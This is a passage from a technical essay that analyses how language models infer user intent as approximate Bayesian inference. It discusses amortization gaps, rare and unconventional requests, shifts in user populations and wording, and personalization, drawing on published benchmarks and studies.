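The rarer an intent is, the clearer the wording has to be. With a ratio of 2,000, C is more probable than A and B together only if more than about one user in 2,000 wants it. If the prior for C is zero, no wording helps, just as no amount of evidence could lead Raventós and colleagues' memorizing estimator to a task outside its list. So an exact Bayesian with a bad enough prior can also fail on a clear request. People who want a summary almost never ask for a deletion by accident, so the true ratio is probably much higher than 2,000.

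Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, gives an example of a request that seems clear but is easy to misread. Someone whose car needs washing asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Soru says leading models frequently answer "walk", but offers no test data. If they do, a likely reason is that "walk" is the right answer to most questions about whether to walk or drive 100 metres.

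### Why a shared network neglects rare requests

Suppose that one type of request makes up one in 100,000 training pairs, and that the network's loss on it is 2 nats above the ideal. The correct response then gets only about 14% of the probability it should have, but the error adds just 0.00002 nats to the average loss. Improving by 0.0002 nats on a type that makes up a tenth of the data would reduce the average loss as much as eliminating this error. The network also has few examples of the rare type to learn from. The 2.1 million pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe would include about 21, and the 13,000 prompts used for InstructGPT would probably include none.

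A network with limited capacity has to share what it learns between requests, and the cost of sharing falls mainly on the rare ones. As an extreme case, imagine a network too small to tell "Make this shorter" from "Delete only the passages I marked", so that it gives both the same probabilities. It minimizes its average loss by pooling the two groups of users:

| Request | Users out of 100,000 | Correct probability of C | Pooled probability of C | Extra loss per user (nats) |
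|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this shorter" | 38,600 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| "Delete only the passages I marked" | 410 | 0.976 | 0.036 | 3.1 |

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that human judgement goes wrong for the same reason. Some studies had found that people underweight priors, and others that they underweight evidence. According to the theory, the brain has a recognition model that maps a question directly to a probability distribution. The model learns to match the true posterior as closely as possible on average, and because its resources are limited, it becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. In an experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues controlled which of the two errors people made by changing the mix of questions.

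The theory is about people, but instruction tuning also minimizes an average error. By analogy, a network tuned mostly on vague requests, where the prior matters most, might react too weakly to an unusually explicit one.

The cost of sharing is the amortization gap, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured in networks that describe each image with a short list of hidden numbers, $z$. An encoder network looks at an image $x$ and guesses the posterior over these numbers, usually restricted to a simple bell-shaped distribution. Let $q$ be the encoder's guess, $q^*$ the best distribution of the permitted shape for that particular image, and $p$ the true posterior. Then

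$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is the error that remains because the permitted shape is too simple. The amortization gap is the additional error from using one encoder for every image. To find $q^*$, the team fitted a separate distribution to each image.

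With the simple distribution, the two gaps were about equal for handwritten digits, at 1.4 and 1.3 nats. For small photographs, the hardest of the three datasets, the approximation gap was 14.8 nats and the amortization gap was 37.5, or 72% of the total. A language model can give a reply almost any probability, so it has little equivalent of the approximation gap, and nearly all of its departure from Bayes' rule should come from sharing one set of weights among all requests. The measured gaps are averages and don't show that unusual images had larger gaps. The expectation that they would rests on the argument about average loss.

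Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on the training images but overfitted, and did worse inference on new images than a model with a more flexible distribution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the network's capacity to help it generalize. These networks were tiny by current standards, but the problem is relevant to rare requests because a large network can memorize 21 examples without learning what they have in common.

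An early result with language models looks like a pure approximation error. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages written in a simple cipher. The model was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The coded text determines the message, so a Bayesian would be certain of the answer however improbable the message was beforehand.

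### Requests that go against convention

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that conflict with the conventions of tuning data. Its eight types of request reverse habits that annotators follow, such as presenting advice as a list. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese translation. Experts wrote the first examples, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. Language models graded the answers, and in a check their grades matched human-verified scores 98% of the time.

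Overall scores on the English questions ranged from 30.4 for the smaller Qwen3 instruct model to 75.7 for OpenAI's o3, all models that newer ones have since replaced. The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, comes in an instruct version that answers directly and a thinking version that writes out its reasoning first:

| What the request requires | Instruct version | Thinking version |
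|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Obeying only the last of several changing instructions | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the facts | 51.9 | 68.5 |
| Seeing that a question resembling a standard problem is simpler | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| Text with a set number of deliberate flaws | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Noticing that a question is faulty | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Giving a set number of wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
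| Advice without the usual lists or paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| **Overall** | **40.3** | **54.2** |

*Scores on the English questions, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Many of these requests are clear. In one, a model had to answer five easy questions and get only one right, but Doubao, a ByteDance model, answered all five correctly. The instruct version of Qwen3 ranked fifth on the version of the test with conventional instructions but fifteenth on the version with unusual ones.

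It is harder to say how much rarity contributes, because Zhang and colleagues base their claim that such instructions are rare on their experience with annotation and don't count them in any dataset. The high score for code without comments fits the explanation, since programmers probably do ask for that. But preference training may also discourage some of the requested behaviour, especially wrong answers, so a model could fail on such a request even if it were common. Researchers could test the explanation better with the openly published data for Olmo 3, by counting each type of instruction in the supervised data and comparing the counts with the model's errors before and after preference training.

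On questions that ask for wrong answers, the thinking version of Qwen3 scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. If the translations are equally clear, an exact Bayesian should do about equally well in both languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 does better in Chinese because its developers are Chinese, which would fit an amortization gap that shrinks with more data. But Claude Opus 4 also scored higher overall in Chinese (73.8) than in English (67.2), and the instruct version of Qwen3 did slightly worse in Chinese on questions that ask for wrong answers. Differences in translation or grading could explain part of the pattern.

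### Reasoning as inference for the case at hand

If the error comes from using one shared mapping for every request, extra computation on each request should reduce it. In the autoencoders, this means starting from the encoder's guess and improving it for each image, which *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes as a way to close the amortization gap. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) reports that networks trained to refine their guesses this way outperformed standard ones on several image and text datasets.

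Written reasoning could play a similar role in a language model. Before answering, the model can restate that the user wants exactly one correct answer, draft five answers and count how many are right. The thinking version of Qwen3 has an overall advantage of 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese, which is consistent with this. But its developers trained the two versions differently, so the advantage could come from the training rather than the reasoning.

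Zhang and colleagues also compared models with their reasoning switched on and off. Doubao and several Qwen3 models did worse with it off. This comparison is better evidence because the weights stay the same, but a model that can switch modes has still been trained in both.

When an autoencoder refines its guess, however, a formula measures whether the new guess is better. A language model has no explicit posterior to check its reasoning against, and the network that misread the request also writes the reasoning. In one of the faulty questions, a full cup weighs 150 grams and the same cup weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. All four options for the weight of the empty cup are wrong. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly calculated 75 grams and identified that this wasn't an option, but it still followed the convention of picking an option and chose 45.

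This type of question is also where the thinking version of Qwen3 did worst, at 5.9. Approximation error may not explain all of that score, because the user never says what to do if no option is right, and someone filling in a form might want the closest one. But the result shows that reasoning can make a model more likely to follow a convention, perhaps because its training rewarded it for always reaching one of the listed answers.

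A follow-up to the cipher experiment tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate on likely answers and common tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them. Reasoning seems to reduce the gap between common and rare cases but not eliminate it.

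Models may also be able to produce the right response to an unusual request but give it too little probability. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. This shows that the models can usually produce the right answer, which makes better training a plausible remedy. But a user who receives a single reply may still be unlikely to get that answer, since an answer with a probability of only 7% has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples.

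### Combining familiar parts

The argument about average loss may overstate how hard rare requests are. "Delete only the passages I marked" may occur once in 100,000 pairs, but a network can learn its parts from requests like "Delete the last paragraph" and "Translate the passages I marked". If the data contain 50 operations and 50 ways of selecting text, there are 2,500 combinations. A network that learns the operations and selections separately has only 100 things to learn, and each appears in the data far more often than any one combination. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) gives the example of arithmetic, where anyone who knows the rules of addition can add two numbers they have never added before.

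Training on varied data encourages this kind of generalization, at least in simple settings. The networks trained by Raventós and colleagues handled regression tasks they had never seen, once the diversity of their training tasks passed a threshold. But those tasks all had the same form, and a new combination of instructions can require a different kind of response.

The formatting questions in *Inverse IFEval* show that models can fail to combine skills they have separately. One asked for a detailed plan for a week's trip without a list or separate paragraphs. Claude Opus 4 and Doubao both avoided the list but divided the text into paragraphs. Each model could surely plan a trip or write an unbroken paragraph when asked for only one of them. But in the training data, a long plan nearly always has a visible structure, so a network could reduce its loss by learning to produce the two together.

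This suggests that models combine familiar parts best when those parts vary independently in training. Requests to delete or translate apply to many selections of text, so a network can learn what each word contributes. A request that reverses a strong association is harder, even if it uses only common words. Researchers could test this by removing one combination from the tuning data while keeping its parts equally common, then varying how strongly each part predicts a different one. If errors depended on how common the parts were, models would handle most rare requests correctly. But if errors depended on the strength of the association, adding more conventional examples could make models worse at unusual requests.

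### Recognizing an unfamiliar request

An assistant could avoid some of these failures if it could detect when a request was unlike its training data. Exact Bayesian inference doesn't automatically provide this ability. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) note that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if the relevant probabilities were known. They distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are known, as with dice, from *ambiguity*, where they are not.

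Their method of detecting ambiguity uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same tasks from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks toward the same solution on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement among them is a sign of novelty. In the experiments, an agent chose between two urns of ten marbles and earned a reward that depended on the colour it drew. The team trained 20 networks on urns of white, green and red marbles, then showed them urns that also contained yellow ones. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the networks disagreed about its value.

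Grau-Moya and colleagues then trained another network to choose an urn using only the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates. During this training they added blue marbles, which the ensemble hadn't been trained on. When blue marbles carried a penalty, the new network learned to avoid urns for which the ensemble's estimates varied widely, and it also avoided yellow marbles the first time they appeared. When blue marbles carried a high reward, it learned to prefer urns with widely varying estimates. The results were similar when an agent moved around a grid collecting marbles.

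Disagreement among networks could help an assistant separate the two causes of error, which a single probability can't do. Suppose several networks give intent C an average probability of 0.5. If every network gives 0.5, their outputs indicate that the wording is vague, and only the user can clarify it. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the request is probably unfamiliar, and the assistant might do better to reason for longer before deciding whether to ask.

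The urn experiments also suggest how such training could go wrong. An assistant that practised on unfamiliar requests where bold guesses usually succeeded would learn to guess boldly, and would do so even on requests where a wrong guess does serious damage.

A more basic difficulty is that language models don't fail independently. Running 20 large models is expensive, and the members of a cheaper ensemble, made by tuning one base model several times, would share everything learned in pretraining. Even models from different companies made similar errors on *Inverse IFEval*. A request for four wrong answers consists of ordinary words, so it isn't visibly new the way a yellow marble is. If every model in the ensemble gave correct answers instead, the ensemble would show no disagreement.

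## When the users differ from those in the training data

In a *prior shift*, users have the same set of intents as in the training data, but in different proportions. In a *wording shift*, users express the same intents in different words than people in the training data did. Some users may also have an intent that nobody in the training data had.

### "Make this shorter" at a copy desk

Suppose the users are a newspaper's copy editors, who usually mark the passages they want deleted. Of these editors, 20% want the text cut to half its length (A), 20% want a one-sentence summary (B) and 60% want only the marked passages deleted (C). They phrase each intent as other users do, so the likelihoods of "Make this shorter" are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Bayes' rule now gives C a probability of 0.68, but the network still gives it 0.03.

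The old posterior is enough to work out the new one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(z \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(z)}{P_{\text{old}}(z)}$$

Dividing by the old prior leaves the likelihood. Multiplying that by the new prior and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior for the new users.

| Intent | Old prior | Copy desk's prior | Weight (new ÷ old) | Network's posterior | Corrected posterior |
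|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cut to half length | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| B: one-sentence summary | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.197 | 0.091 |
| C: delete only the marked passages | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.026 | 0.682 |

Without the correction, an assistant that acts on the reading to which it assigns the highest probability satisfies 23% of the editors who type these words, when it could satisfy 68%. Its average log loss for these editors is 2.70, which is worse than the 1.10 for a uniform guess.

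An explicit program can apply the formula in one line, but an end-to-end network can't apply it directly because it outputs probabilities for words, not for intents. A developer could sample many replies, group them by the reading they reflect and reweight the groups. But this requires the old priors, which instruction datasets don't record, and the weights magnify any error in the network's probabilities. If the network's probability for C were 0.01 instead of 0.026, the corrected probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.68. Preference training increases the error. With the reward described earlier and β = 0.3, the network's probability for C is about 0.003, and the same weights raise it only to 0.19.

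Wording shifts are harder to correct. To "table" a proposal means to put it forward for discussion in British English, but to postpone it in American English. An assistant that learned the verb from Americans will misread a British user even if both groups postpone proposals equally often. The formula still works if we replace the ratio of priors with a ratio of likelihoods, $P_{\text{new}}(x \mid z)/P_{\text{old}}(x \mid z)$, but we then need a number for every combination of intent and wording instead of one for each intent.

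If an intent was absent from the training data, such as wanting whole paragraphs removed from the end until the article fits the page, no weight can give it a nonzero probability. A trained network may still handle that intent, as Raventós and colleagues' networks handled new regression tasks, but the formula doesn't explain how.

### When a network leaves Bayes' rule altogether

Scientists who train networks on simulated data have studied these failures most closely. They write a simulator with hidden parameters, such as the properties of a neuron, use it to generate many pairs of parameters and data, and train a network to infer the parameters from the data. Real data often differ from the simulations, a mismatch called a *simulation gap*.

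*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for this kind of inference, contrasts such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior separately for each dataset. A sampler that converges returns the posterior of the stated model, even when that model describes reality badly. A trained network lacks this guarantee, and under a simulation gap its output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

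A change of users can cause two kinds of error. When an editor at the copy desk writes "Make this shorter," the request is familiar, so the network will probably give its old answer, which is what Bayes' rule implies for the old users but may be wrong for editors. An editor's message full of newspaper jargon may be unlike anything in training, and then the answer may not be right for either group.

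Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, demonstrate the second error on a problem whose exact posterior is known. The task is to infer ten hidden numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, from one noisy measurement of each. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated cases, then gave it measurements close to 2. The exact posterior for each hidden number is centred near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The network's posterior had almost no spread, which wrongly implied near certainty.

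Their remedy uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$P(x) = \frac{P(x \mid z)\,P(z)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

The left side doesn't depend on $z$, so the right side must be the same for every intent. For the original users of "Make this shorter", the ratios for A, B and C are all 0.386. If we put in the copy desk's priors but keep the network's old posterior, they become 0.13, 0.20 and 11.6. Because these ratios differ, we can detect the error without knowing what any editor wanted. Mishra and colleagues therefore add a *self-consistency loss*, the variance of the logarithm of this ratio, and compute it on unlabeled real data. They prove that, when the likelihood is known, only the exact posterior minimizes this loss.

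With 32 unlabelled observations, the network's posterior on the toy problem became almost exact, even for measurements far from both the simulations and the unlabelled data. The team then applied the method to air travel from 15 European countries to the United States, using a model in which one year's change in passenger numbers affects the next year's. The standard network's posterior for the strength of that effect differed from a reference calculation by 0.161 on average in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Training on unlabelled data from eight of the countries reduced the difference to 0.054, and using all 15 reduced it to 0.009.

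The method restores the posterior under the developer's stated model, so it doesn't correct an outdated prior by itself. If the developer keeps the old priors, the three ratios for "Make this shorter" already agree, and the extra training would leave C at 0.026. The method also works best with a known likelihood. If a network has to learn the likelihood too, the likelihood and posterior estimates can agree and both be wrong. Mishra and colleagues still found an improvement in that case, but a smaller one.

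A prior shift in astronomy produced a worse result. In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) trained networks to infer a star's temperature, surface gravity and iron content from its spectrum. The 100,000 training stars followed a prior for the Milky Way, but the 1,000 test stars came from a stream of stars with unusually few heavy elements. The same simulated physics linked a star's properties to its spectrum in both groups. Some methods also used 10,000 unlabelled spectra from the stream.

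| Method | Calibration (0 is ideal, negative is overconfident) | Average log density at the true values (higher is better) | Error in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | −0.29 | −8.15 | 1.58 |
| Self-consistency with a learned likelihood | −0.49 | −33.67 | 5.84 |
| Network with a learned error model | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.45 |

*Results for the stellar stream, from O'Callaghan and colleagues.*

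The standard network was overconfident, and the self-consistency loss with a learned likelihood made it much worse. The best method, introduced by O'Callaghan and colleagues, learns how much extra noise to add to the simulator so that its output resembles the real data. This mainly improved the calibration of the uncertainty, while the estimates themselves improved only slightly. The comparison doesn't include an exact calculation with the Milky Way prior, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the old prior and how much from the network's departure from Bayes' rule.

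A language model is in a weaker position than any of these networks because its developers have no simulator of users. They therefore lack both the known likelihood that made self-consistency work and a list of parameters to check. The shift is also hard to detect. Kühmichel and colleagues' software looks for real data that are untypical of the simulations, but each "Make this shorter" from the copy desk looks ordinary. The share of users who type those words also rises only slightly, from 38.6% to 44%.

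### A speaker who can't be trusted to imply things

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice a wording shift during a conversation. The model follows two speakers' instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out the colour or the number of blocks, as in "stack 3 blocks", and the natural inference is that the new structure matches the previous one. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when that inference is right. Literal Lisa leaves out details just as often, but the inference is wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model finds out what the speaker had in mind.

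In one experiment the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In another they could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the natural inference is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $20p - 10$ points on average and asking earns 5, so asking is better only when $p$ is below 0.75. A builder who has learned the speakers' habits should therefore ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

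| Model | Made the natural inference with Pia | Made the natural inference with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures when questions were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

*Results from Bila and colleagues. The first two columns of results come from the experiment without questions, and the question counts are averages per speaker.*

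All three models, which newer ones have since replaced, were over 95% accurate on complete instructions from either speaker. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People who did the same task showed a larger difference than any of the models. Gemini's confidence also stayed low after the speaker changed from Lisa to Pia, which rarely happened with people.

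The models failed in different ways. Claude hardly changed its view of Lisa, so it failed to infer how she uses words. GPT-5.1 did change its view when asked for ratings, but it asked Lisa no questions, so it seems to have failed to act on its beliefs. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything, which lost it about 59 points with Pia, whose answers always confirmed the obvious reading. This diagnosis is tentative because the models gave no ratings in the experiment with questions and may have formed different beliefs there.

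People did ask questions more often with one speaker than the other. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's. Their situation was different, though, since they lost no points for asking and never received an answer.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then named relevant conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly internet searches.

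When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group at this, and no better at choosing what to do.

The transcripts suggest that the drop had several causes, not only models misreading ordinary people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, so more than half of the drop came later, when participants failed to pick the right suggestion from those they had received. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, and only 34% of these were correct.

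The earlier part of the drop, from 95% to about 69%, has mixed causes too. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even exact Bayesian inference can't account for a symptom the user never mentions, although a good assistant would ask. The models also made errors of their own. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and a difference in intent can't plausibly explain why one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

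The trial also compared real users with simulated ones. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than the people did. The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a given combination was unrelated to people's success. Simulated users are a population with its own wording, so a model that infers their intent well may not do so with people. This weakens the evidence from other tests with simulated users, such as tests of instructions given in pieces.

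The participants all lived in the UK and spoke English, so the trial is weak evidence about dialects or about people writing in a second language. A direct test would give the same goal to speakers of several dialects and to English learners at several levels, and have each person write a request for it. If a model misread one group's requests more often than members of that group did, the model would have a problem with that group's wording. If the model and the group's members misread the requests equally often, the requests were probably vague.

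### Context as evidence about the population

The copy desk example assumes that the network sees only three words. A real assistant may also see a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a memory of earlier conversations or a list of the user's past choices. If $c$ is this context, the posterior becomes

$$P(z \mid x, c) \propto P(x \mid z, c)\,P(z \mid c)$$

and both the prior and the likelihood can depend on who is asking. If the training data included many kinds of users with revealing contexts, a copy desk would be one more familiar case. This answers in principle Liu and colleagues' argument that a model has to fall back on the average user.

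Even a short history with a user can change the network's prediction considerably. Suppose that 1% of the users in training work at desks like this one and the other 99% are the original users. On a new user's first "Make this shorter", the ideal network gives C a probability of 0.03. If that user wants only the marked passages deleted, the probability of C on their next such request is 0.19. After a second deletion it is 0.62, because each deletion is 30 times as probable from a user at a desk as from an original user.

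Simulation-based science has a similar technique. Kühmichel and colleagues describe networks that receive a description of the prior as an extra input and are trained on many priors, so that a user can change the prior without retraining. The alternative is to learn the likelihood alone and add the prior later. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (Rosso and Mayo, 2025) notes that such methods handle changing priors better but need sampling for each new case, so they lose much of the speed of amortization.

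Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, build the inference about the user into a reward model. An encoder network reads a few of a user's past comparisons, $H$, and outputs a distribution $q(u \mid H)$ over a hidden description $u$ of that user. The reward model then predicts which of two responses, $a$ or $b$, the user will prefer. Training maximizes

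$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim q(u \mid H)}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid a, b, u)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u \mid H)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

The expectation rewards descriptions that predict the user's choices, and the penalty keeps them close to a prior $p(u)$. This is literally amortized inference about the user, with an explicit approximate posterior.

The team tested it on artificial users who ranked responses by a single quality. With two users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, a Llama 2 reward model that pooled their choices predicted 47% of them correctly, and the new method predicted 76%. With four users and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 53% and 61%. Pooling was bound to do badly because the team had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed. The tests also used only a few types of user, all of which the encoder had seen in training. They show that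 past choices can identify a user's type when it is already known, but they don't show whether the method works for new types. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the language model's responses depend on the inferred user as well.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a model on new users. It treats each user as a separate task, as in meta-learning, and trains the model to predict a user's preferences from a few of their past ones, given as text in the prompt. In one version, the model writes a short description of the user before using it to answer, which makes part of the inference visible. Since few datasets record many preferences per person, the team generated over a million preferences from synthetic users. They found that this data had to be both varied and consistent for the training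 to carry over to real people.

Responses from the trained model beat unpersonalized ones in 87% of comparisons for synthetic users and 70% for real people asking open-ended questions. A rate of 50% would mean no advantage. The two figures come from different evaluations, so the gap between them can't be attributed only to the change from synthetic to real users. But the real people were not in the training data, so the 70% is decent evidence that a model can learn to infer a new person's preferences from a few choices. It doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right, or that people with unusual preferences benefit as much as others.

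Context helps only if the model has learned in training to use it. Claude's guesses about Lisa barely changed even though her mistakes were all in the conversation, and the untuned models in Qiu and colleagues' flight task learned little from a traveller's choices. On a user's first request, the model also has no history to use.

Researchers could test how well a model uses context by describing the copy desk's habits in a system prompt. If this changes only the prior, the odds of C against A for "Make this shorter" should rise by a factor of 90, from 1:30 to 3:1. The factor should be the same for "Cut this down" and every other wording, because the likelihoods cancel. If it varied between wordings, the prompt would be changing the model's likelihoods as well as its prior. A smaller shift would be easier to measure.
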